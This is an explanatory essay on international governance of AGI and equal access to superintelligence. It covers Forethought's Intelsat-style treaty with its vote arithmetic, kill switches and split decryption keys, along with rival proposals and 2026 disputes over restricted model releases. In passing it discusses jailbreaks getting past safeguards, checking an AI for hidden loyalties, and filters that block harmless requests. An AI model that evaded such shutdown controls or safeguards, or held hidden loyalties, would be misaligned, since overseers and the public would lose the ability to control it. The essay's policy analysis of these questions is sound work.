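Rival superintelligences that sign a treaty may end up under a single enforcer anyway. Countries could instead build one system together and divide control of it before it becomes powerful. The project would keep its lead, which would leave some time for safety work, but no single company or government would own the system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops this idea in detail and includes a draft treaty. The proposed organisation is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite network.

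### The organisation it copies

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US didn't need partners to build them. It had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company it had created for the job, had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. The US chose partners because a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries than one it imposed, and because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

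Each country's share of the votes was based on its use of the system, initially measured by its international telephone traffic. The US began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the US also needed the support of countries holding another 12.5% of the total vote, which had to include some European countries. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most votes were unanimous. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

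The allies accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US at 40% of the votes and took management of the system away from COMSAT. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, so the US was giving up later influence it would probably lose anyway in exchange for control of the early decisions. With AGI, the US might be much stronger when the first terms end than when they began, and Forethought concedes that this may make the US less willing to accept such a trade. But the allies are better placed than in 1964 in one respect, because the US relies on them for chipmaking.

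### Members and shares

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan is more important to that supply chain than any of those four, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China could buy shares but couldn't be a founder, because Forethought assumes the US would refuse.

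| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally between countries and half by population |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has stopped training frontier models of its own and hasn't attacked the members. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause at dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would gladly accept in exchange for the ability to stop and start.

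### Working the votes

An ordinary decision takes a simple majority, so the US can make it alone. A major decision takes two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include what the AI is aligned to, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. The US is 14.7 percentage points short of two thirds, and it also needs the support of five other founders. Any four founders can block a major decision. The US can block anything by itself, because everyone else has only 48% of the votes.

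If all nine founders agree, their 67% is a third of a percentage point more than they need to outvote the rest of the world on every question, even if China had bought all the shares for sale. A reader of Forethought's proposal on LessWrong called this a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes. The 67% belongs to all nine founders, not just the Five Eyes, but the reader was right that the outsiders could do little.

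The arithmetic changes because companies and individuals can hold shares but can't vote. If the project counts only the votes that countries hold, the US share of the vote rises as companies and individuals buy shares. It reaches two thirds once 22% of the equity is non-voting, since 52/78 is two thirds. If companies bought the whole 23%, the US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It would also have 67.5% at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

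Only the founders' rule would then stop the US from making major decisions alone. Forethought's draft treaty leaves this rule out and requires only two thirds of the vote. That is presumably an oversight, and easy to correct, but the treaty as written might not limit the US at all.

It also matters which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes the choice of company, the enforcement of the agreement and whether a country is in good standing. A general safety policy also needs a two-thirds vote. The list doesn't include how the project divides its computing power between safety work and making the AI more capable. That may be the most important decision during a fast takeoff, and the US could make it every week without anyone else's approval.

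### Why the votes are fixed and weighted

Forethought wants to keep each country's voting power fixed because AGI could make populations grow extremely fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If every person had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. A country that began with a million digital citizens and doubled their number every month would have more than eight billion after 13 months.

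Giving each country one vote would avoid this but would strongly favour small states. A country of three million people would have over a hundred times as many votes per person as the US, which would never agree to it. Weighted votes solve that problem for now, but Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change. This is another reason for it to want a temporary arrangement.

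### How much do the missing billions matter?

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Forethought itself calls the selection "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

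Its other defence uses the factor-of-ten scale discussed in connection with the Oversight Committee. Going from a dictatorship to a large democracy covers eight factors of ten, and including everyone else adds only about one more. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say they care about this because a good future needs a variety of moral views and compromises between them. Including a wider range of people also makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful.

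This works well as an argument about priorities. If insisting on a global democracy led the US to go ahead alone, the world would have risked the eight factors of ten trying to gain the last one.

Population size is a doubtful measure of moral diversity, though. If 1% of humanity holds some view, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one person in a random group of 500 holds it. Adding another hundred million people would bring in few missing views that are common, so how people are chosen matters far more than how many there are. Five hundred people drawn at random from the whole world might well hold more varied moral views than 760 million people in nine American-led allies.

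It also isn't obvious whom to count. Nine governments would cast the founders' votes, and the hundreds of millions of people they represent would have a say only as long as elections, parliaments and courts can still control their leaders.

Moral diversity doesn't settle whether the plan is fair. People may deserve a say in a decision because it will govern their lives, even if their opinions add nothing new. On this view, the plan wrongs the more than seven billion people it excludes. Excluding them could also cause practical problems. The same LessWrong reader doubted that South America or the Middle East would accept rule by a group whose leading member has removed or bombed governments there. Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative is rule by one government or one company. That is a good reason to accept an unfair beginning, but not to let the founders keep their powers forever.

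The draft treaty therefore requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Five years may be far too long in a fast takeoff. If progress runs at ten times its ordinary speed, five years will bring fifty years' worth of progress, and the superintelligence will have existed for most of those five years. The treaty also has no provision for what happens if the members can't agree on new terms. Since nothing passes without US approval, the US could keep the old terms by refusing every alternative.

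### Off-switches and split keys

Half of the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the US tried to take full control after the project built AGI. For the same reason, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that decrypting them required at least six of the nine countries.

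Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Let K be the number that decrypts the weights. A computer picks five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and forms the curve

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore K, which is its value at x = 0. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about K. Their points would fit every possible value of K, and because the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number, they wouldn't make any value more likely than another.

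This protects the weights in storage, but to use the system, the project has to decrypt them on chips, half of which are in the United States. A government that seized those machines while they were running might be able to copy the weights.

Forethought also suspects that the US wouldn't tolerate foreign kill switches. It mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the location of the data centres, the other eight founders could destroy half of the project's computing power, but the US would keep the rest and probably have the strongest AI in the world.

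### Three other ways to share control

Other proposals divide power differently, and each has its own main obstacle.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Who decides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with others able to buy in | The US on ordinary matters, the US and at least five other founders on major ones | The US has to accept limits on a lead it already has |
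| Bridge-power partnership | Capable countries other than the US and China | Appointed managers under the members' oversight | The members have far fewer chips |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Directors and shareholders, under the host government's rules | Investors have to trust the host not to seize the company |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Ideally every leading AI power | An international body that a minority of members can stop | Rivals have to hand over most of their advanced chips |

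*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a project that includes neither superpower. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources that can't keep up with the frontier alone. They would pool their chips, data and researchers, and would give managers enough freedom to act quickly. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who wrote about deterrence.)

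The difficulty is scale, since the US had nearly 14 times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025, by the blueprint's own figures. Talent looks more promising, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, though some have already left for American labs and the partnership would have to bring them back. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership doesn't have to lead the field to be worthwhile, because even a strong second-rank model would give members secure access and more influence over international rules.

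That case for the partnership is reasonable if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff, a project that is a year behind gives its members no control over the leading system. The partnership may be most useful as a threat. Forethought thinks allies could persuade the US to share control partly by preparing an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European joint venture that broke Boeing's hold on the airliner market. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Such threats would be hard to believe now, but governments might behave very differently if they thought AGI was close.

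In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more existing AI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies. Rich and powerful people in many countries would then lose money if anyone seized or sabotaged a company, which should make them want to protect it.

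Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a national project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. An American government project would score about 0.96 worldwide even if every American had an equal stake in it, because 95.8% of humanity would have none. He estimates that global share ownership would score between 0.90 and 0.92. The improvement is small, though taxes on the profits could increase it.

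Owning shares is also different from having control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public owned a million of the one-vote shares and the founders owned 1,100 of the 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have 52% of the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely as well as shares, but nothing in the model guarantees that.

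Bostrom's best argument against a treaty is historical. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill made written agreements on atomic energy, including a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war unless both agreed to end it. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946. In American courts, a later law can override a treaty, whereas the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, including foreigners' property. Bostrom therefore thinks shareholders may have better protection than treaty partners. That seems right about money, but a shareholder who was fairly compensated for a seized superintelligence would still have lost all influence over it.

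Some of Bostrom's readers objected to giving an enormous windfall to founders and early investors who they believed had made a catastrophe more likely. He replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules, and that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily.

Multi-sovereign deterrence would give other countries the strongest power to intervene. It adds an international body to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described. The body would gather most advanced chips at a few closely watched sites and develop AI there. Something like 30% of the member states could shut the sites down remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb them, so they would be far from cities. If the scheme worked, nobody would have to race, because nobody else would have enough chips to win.

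The body would have a strong executive at first, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which brought French and West German heavy industry under a joint authority a few years after the Second World War. Later, countries would get more of the computing power back for approved uses, in shares that better reflected population and need. The weakest part of the plan is how to begin. Rivals would have to give up their chips while they still distrusted each other, and one proposed way to pressure them is to announce in advance what would justify an attack. Such announcements might deter a race but could also start a war.

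Bostrom describes a less drastic switch. Each of M countries gets a cryptographic key, and the data centres run only while at least N of those countries keep sending approval. Choosing N is difficult because making wrongful shutdowns less likely also makes justified ones less likely. Suppose nine foreign countries hold keys, and each independently has a 10% chance of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as blackmail. If any three can stop the system, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 5.3%. If it takes six, the chance is below 0.01%. Now suppose the host really is seizing power, and each country has a 50% chance of noticing in time and daring to act. If any three can stop the system, they will do so 91% of the time. If it takes six, they will succeed only 25% of the time.

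### When the system's power lies elsewhere

All these switches act on chips, so they are a strong check early on, while the system's power consists of computation in known buildings. But at that stage nobody has a clear reason to use them. They matter much less once the system has designed weapons, built factories and trained an army of robots, because those would remain after a shutdown. By then the other founders' hospitals and banks may also depend on the system, so turning it off would hurt those founders.

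Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The best safeguard in its plan may be the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. The US couldn't change this requirement alone if the founders' rule applied. A system that refused to help the US break the agreement would protect the other members wherever its power lay, but the founders would first have to check it for hidden loyalties.

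### Outsiders, delay and capture

A joint project also gives excluded countries a reason to steal its weights, cut corners to catch up, or attack its data centres. This reason is stronger because the first project might become a world government. Forethought proposes promising outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

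China might find this hard to trust. Its votes would have little effect while the founders agreed, and the members would decide whether it was in good standing. It would also know how the US treated Britain in 1946. That same year, the US proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted. One of Forethought's readers thought the plan failed because the nuclear arms race had already begun, and suspected that the race to AGI had too.

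Negotiations may also take too long. The Intelsat agreements took two years to negotiate after Congress authorised the project, and a fast takeoff might be over by then. Forethought has also sketched an emergency convention, in which the US would pause frontier development for a month once AI passed certain thresholds and convene other countries to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work.

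Once the project existed, bureaucracy could slow it enough that it lost its lead. Forethought replies that the US could make most decisions quickly by itself and that an experienced company would do the technical work. This would help, but only by giving the other countries less control. Bostrom doubts that a civilian project with staff from many countries could keep its secrets, and a reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading. A rival that stole the weights could use them without following the founders' safety rules.

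Finally, a single project gives anyone who wants to rule the world a single target. MacAskill and Hadshar respond with a simple model. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and n leaders have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four leaders. Under Forethought's rules, six founders would have to agree to change what the AI is aligned to, which lowers the chance to 0.0064%. But the American president alone can make any decision that counts as ordinary, so the chance there is still 20%.

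But like the members of the Oversight Committee, these leaders may not be independent. One commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's article noted that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own political opponents. A single movement could therefore win power in several member countries and control all their votes. He preferred to avoid single points of failure where possible and to design institutions that could survive many failures at once.

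The Intelsat plan's author takes the danger of concentrated power seriously, and has grown more hesitant about an international project since writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that better software alone will produce only a modest intelligence explosion, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If so, the world would have less need for one dominant project and so less reason to risk someone seizing control of it.

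## What would equal access to a superintelligence require?

A country's vote in a joint project doesn't give its residents access to the superintelligence. In 2026 the heads of Meta and OpenAI promised to make advanced AI available to everyone, and others have proposed sharing its computing power or profits. These plans differ a lot in what they would make equal, and several would leave the owner of the system about as powerful as before.

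### Five things to share

People could share five things equally: use of the system, its computing power, its weights, its income and votes on its rules. An equal share of one doesn't guarantee an equal share of the others.

Equal access would require more than letting everyone use the same model, because a student with a free account might get a few minutes of its time each day while a bank runs ten thousand copies. The owner could give each person the same amount of computing power, but would still decide which requests the system refuses. Publishing the weights removes that control, because people can then run and alter the system themselves. But a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, which is far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent chips.

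People can receive equal income from a superintelligence without having equal access to it. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and they don't need to own an oil well to receive it. A lab could likewise send everyone on Earth an equal payment and keep the system for itself. Equal votes don't guarantee equal access either, since a majority might decide that only hospitals and the police may use the system.

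### Eighteen minutes a day

Suppose a lab can run 100 million copies of a superintelligence at once and shares them equally among eight billion people. Each copy then serves 80 people, so each person gets 18 minutes a day with one. If a copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it can do as much thinking in those 18 minutes as a person does in 15 hours. Hardly anyone today can afford that much expert help every day.

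If the owner keeps 1% before sharing out the rest, everyone else loses about 11 seconds a day and would probably never notice. The owner, however, gets a million copies that run without pause. To match that, 81 million people, nearly the population of Germany, would have to pool their entire shares and agree on how to use them.

The reserve matters even more if the owner uses it to improve the system. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If the owner applied that gain only to the reserved 1%, it would produce slightly more intelligence than the other 99% combined. Zuckerberg proposes that labs commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's individual goals. By his own figure, a majority isn't enough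 unless everyone's share also runs the improved model.

### Selling it or giving it away

In June 2026 Cotra proposed requiring AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. She wants to stop a company from keeping a vast superintelligent workforce to itself and using it to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military. A third party would have to check compliance.

Her rule gives everyone the same right to buy, but some people can afford much less than others. AI models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model costs at least $40 for every million tokens it writes. If a copy writes 50 tokens a second, 18 minutes a day costs at least $2.16. A lawyer in London could easily afford that, but the World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. The company could also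 follow the rule and still run far more copies than it sells.

The rule would also shorten the leader's lead, because a rival lab could buy the model and use it for its own research. This helps prevent a dictatorship, but it leaves less time for safety work, which the lead was meant to provide.

Zuckerberg proposes giving each person an AI agent that pursues that person's goals instead of the company's. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want more. He had promised "personal superintelligence" in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), and he returned to the idea in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), two weeks before the longer essay.

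He argues that people with competing interests keep each other in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. This is a good argument when both sides have about the same amount of help. If access is auctioned, though, a large company can outbid the person who is suing it. The economics writer Noah Smith describes a further problem in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*. In a contest such as a lawsuit or a cyberattack, neither side can risk using a worse model than its opponent, so both have to keep paying for the best one. Selling AI to everybody could therefore make a few companies extremely rich.

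In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promised more than Zuckerberg did. He wrote that everyone should have AI with a lot of computing power, and that democratic processes, rather than labs alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. That would cover use, computing power and votes, but he didn't explain how the votes would work. He also wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI would apparently decide when, though it promises to be open about its reasons.

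### Who keeps the controls?

Critics accuse both companies of promoting wide access while keeping control of the system. The Decoder points out that Altman proposes giving people access to AI as the alternative to a few powerful companies, but leaves out a market of many competing providers. OpenAI can therefore stay at the centre and still call the result decentralised. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders (Euronews, 2026), but its new principles do not. Altman told a podcaster in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI, but Wheatley (2026) notes that OpenAI's strongest models are still entirely closed.

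The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, makes a similar complaint about Meta. Zuckerberg wants faster approval for data centres and legal protection for training on other companies' models, both of which would help his business. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) But a proposal that benefits a company can still be right, so it's more useful to ask what each company would give up. Zuckerberg has given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This is a real but modest concession, because he also acknowledges that, as founder, he controls the company. Meta would also keep most of the income, and according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), its policies let it train its AI on nearly every conversation people have with the service.

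In 2024, Altman suggested a more equal arrangement in which everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. People call this universal basic compute. The right to sell makes a slice valuable to someone who needs money more than advice, but it also lets one buyer collect many slices. If 1% of people sold theirs to the same buyer, that buyer would have a million copies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would make the slices worth much less to the poor.

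### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights takes the most control away from its owner. Once people have copies, the owner can't raise the price, add restrictions or cut anyone off. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights.

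Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei replied that he had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good, and Anthropic proposed in the reply mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Next Web had earlier called the case for leaving powerful models with a few accountable labs coherent but extremely convenient for Anthropic. The White House had also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike such models, but it doesn't weaken the safety argument that anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

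Open weights also do less for equality than they seem to. A few large companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so they could run more copies of a published superintelligence than everyone else combined. The companies that defend open weights also don't publish all their models. Zuckerberg promised to release "some" open models, and OpenAI released a couple of open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed.

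### Sharing the income

Other plans leave the system with its owner and share its profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. Companies can make this promise early at little expected cost, because each knows it probably won't earn that much.

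Suppose a company owes half of any profit above 1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year, and its profit reaches 5% of world output. It would pay out $2.4 trillion a year, or about $300 for every person on Earth. This would make a big difference to the poorest people. But the company would keep $3.6 trillion a year and control of the superintelligence, and it could reduce what it owes by spending more of its revenue on research, which would lower its profit.

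Under international benefit-sharing, countries might receive money, medicines, chips or the use of models. Forethought's Intelsat plan sets aside a tenth of its shares for this. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since it promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Money and medicines are the safest to share, but they give the receiving countries the least control. A corrupt government might also keep its country's share for itself.

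### Who got the strongest models in 2026

A few companies and officials decided who could use the most capable models of 2026. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations got access for defensive work. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. The European Commission had to negotiate its own access and confirmed an agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land.

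The next day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking officials to design a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government. Developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

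On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the company received a US export control order covering both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, and didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it took both versions offline for all customers.

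The concern turned out to come from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it's right, the order took a useful tool from a very large number of people and barely hindered attackers. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

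OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to restrictions beforehand. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. GPT-5.6 went to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. The government approved a broad launch in July.

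Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument from the political right. Conner warns that the government could secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants public rules and courts that can overrule the decision. Anthropic also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

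These restrictions lasted only a few weeks. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which matters little at an ordinary pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, those 19 days would equal about six months of progress at the ordinary pace, and whoever kept access would be far ahead of everyone else.

### Attackers and owners

If everyone can use a superintelligence, so can people who want to hurt others. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and this is a strong argument if everyone has an equal share. If one person in a million would use the system for an attack, those 8,000 people would together have 100 copies. If everyone else spent just 1% of their shares on defence, the defenders would have about 10,000 times as many copies as the attackers.

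This protection disappears if attackers get the weights, because they can then run as many copies as they have chips for. It also fails when an attack needs very little thinking. Someone who wants to release a disease may only need the system to answer a few questions, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

Zuckerberg would deal with biological weapons mainly by controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Newton objects that this plan provides no way to deal with a harm the world can't recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples is reckless when a weapon might kill most people the first time someone uses it, though it works for most crimes because society survives the first one.

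Keeping the system for a few trusted users would make it easier for them to seize power. Dean Ball, who works on this problem at OpenAI, thinks the balance of power is wrong in a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions, and also in one where individuals lack broad control over their own tools. He wants collective restrictions only for a small class of serious risks. That seems sensible, but a superintelligence would make this class larger, since it could teach people to do many dangerous things that only experts can do now.

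Some people would rather put off the choice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told the Associated Press that Meta's path leads to human disempowerment, and Fortune (2026) reports that he wants governments to help pause advanced AI and develop controllable tools instead. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, asked the US government for a way to slow development.

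### The same guarded service for everyone

Everyone could use the same superintelligence through a service with the same safeguards, which nobody, including the owner, could switch off in private. This would be a compromise between publishing the system and restricting it to a few users.

Anthropic's latest models show that part of this is practical. Fable 5.2, for general use, and Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made almost no difference to ordinary users in that field. The gap is presumably much larger in cybersecurity, where the safeguards are triggered more often. Access is still unequal, because security and biology researchers can apply for the less restricted version, and Anthropic decides who gets it.

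Some exceptions are hard to avoid, since people who defend a hospital's computers have to look for the same flaws that an attacker would. A fairer system could limit each exception to a particular task and period, require approval from several independent bodies, and record it publicly. Everyone would receive the resulting patches. To stop the owner from making secret exceptions, no single party should hold the complete weights, because its engineers could then remove the safeguards from their own copy. Splitting the decryption key among several parties, as Forethought proposes for countries, would help prevent this.

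Safeguards also fail sometimes. Anthropic thinks that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If each of the 8,000 would-be attackers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.9999^8000, or about 55%.

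Monitoring can catch some of these attempts, but it reduces people's privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps its customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what people ask. Both policies have good reasons, but a company can't search for dangerous requests in conversations it can't read. Anthropic is developing a partial solution for businesses, in which automated checks run on data that stays in the customer's own systems. The same method might work for individuals if independent experts could confirm that the checks report only serious dangers.

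The same safeguards don't affect everyone equally. A ban on detailed virology makes no difference to most people, but it may end a virologist's project. So a vote on the rules matters even when everyone has the same service. If the owner alone writes the safeguards, it could also define criticism of the owner as dangerous.

### Conditions that outsiders could test

A promise of equal access is worth more if someone outside the company can check it. The six conditions below are specific enough to test.

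| Condition | A possible test | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same model | Inspectors compare the model that staff use with the public one | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were one model with different safeguards |
| Everyone gets it on the same date | A tamper-proof log records when anyone first uses it | Around 20 approved companies got GPT-5.6 first |
| Everyone gets enough computing power | Testers with no money measure what they receive each day | Meta promised free versions but no fixed amount |
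| Nobody has a private exemption | Testers posing as executives and officials make forbidden requests | Vetted organisations could apply for fewer restrictions |
| The owner can't withdraw it at will | A court or independent body has to approve any withdrawal | One government order took two models offline the same day |
| Outsiders verify all of this | Inspectors choose which data centres and records to examine | Officials kept the federal framework secret |

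The second condition needs some flexibility, because somebody has to test a dangerous system before billions of people use it. Early testers could be allowed to look for faults but not to use the system to plan investments or improve the next model. Zuckerberg's plan would break this condition, since he wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models and thinks the government may need a head start in using them. There are good defensive reasons for this head start, but it would also help a president who wanted to stay in office illegally.

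A minimum amount of computing power keeps people from being left out but doesn't limit the owner, so equal access also needs a maximum. If the owner could use at most 0.01% of the system instead of 1%, the owner would still have 10,000 copies, but a group of 800,000 people could match that.

Withdrawal is the most difficult condition, because people would want to stop the system quickly if it turned out to be misaligned. One reasonable rule is that an emergency withdrawal applies to everyone, including the owner, and ends automatically unless a court extends it. An owner who also loses access has less reason to invent an emergency. But this rule conflicts with Bradshaw's scenario, in which the superintelligence has to keep guarding the world against later unaligned AIs. Some copies would have to keep running for that job, and if it took as much as 1% of the total, a million copies would again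 be working outside the equal shares. A public body with narrow powers would have to direct them, because otherwise protection would become the largest private exemption from equal access.

### Would people keep their access?

People who can't defend their access will keep it only as long as it suits the owner. In the eighteen-minute example, an owner who cut everyone off would go from one million copies to 100 million. A lab that cut off its customers today would lose the revenue it needs for chips and staff, which is probably a better safeguard than any promise. For example, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back online at least as much as its customers did.

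The safeguard gets weaker as AI takes over paid work. An owner whose machines can build more chips and power stations doesn't need customers, just as the automated state that Ball fears doesn't need willing taxpayers. Ball thinks people could lose control of their lives even while they still vote. He borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who used it for written limits that can't stop people from seizing power. A legal right to 18 minutes a day would be just as fragile if the owner controlled the AI used by the courts and the army.

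Zuckerberg would reply that access itself gives people power, because they can use it to start businesses, expose corruption and organise. He is partly right. If 80 million people pooled their shares, they would have a million copies working for them, which would make them a formidable political movement. But those copies would run on the owner's chips, and the owner could turn them off as soon as the movement became a threat. The movement would be much safer if courts, several governments or the users themselves controlled some of the chips and held part of the key to the weights.

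Such protections will be easiest to win while AI companies still need other people's money, land and electricity. Meta needed all three for its $50 billion data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Zuckerberg writes that teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year from the extra tax revenue. But the public had no say in the terms of the deal. Newton cites a New York Times investigation which found that it involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and up to $10 billion in sales tax breaks, and that state officials held no public meeting before announcing it.
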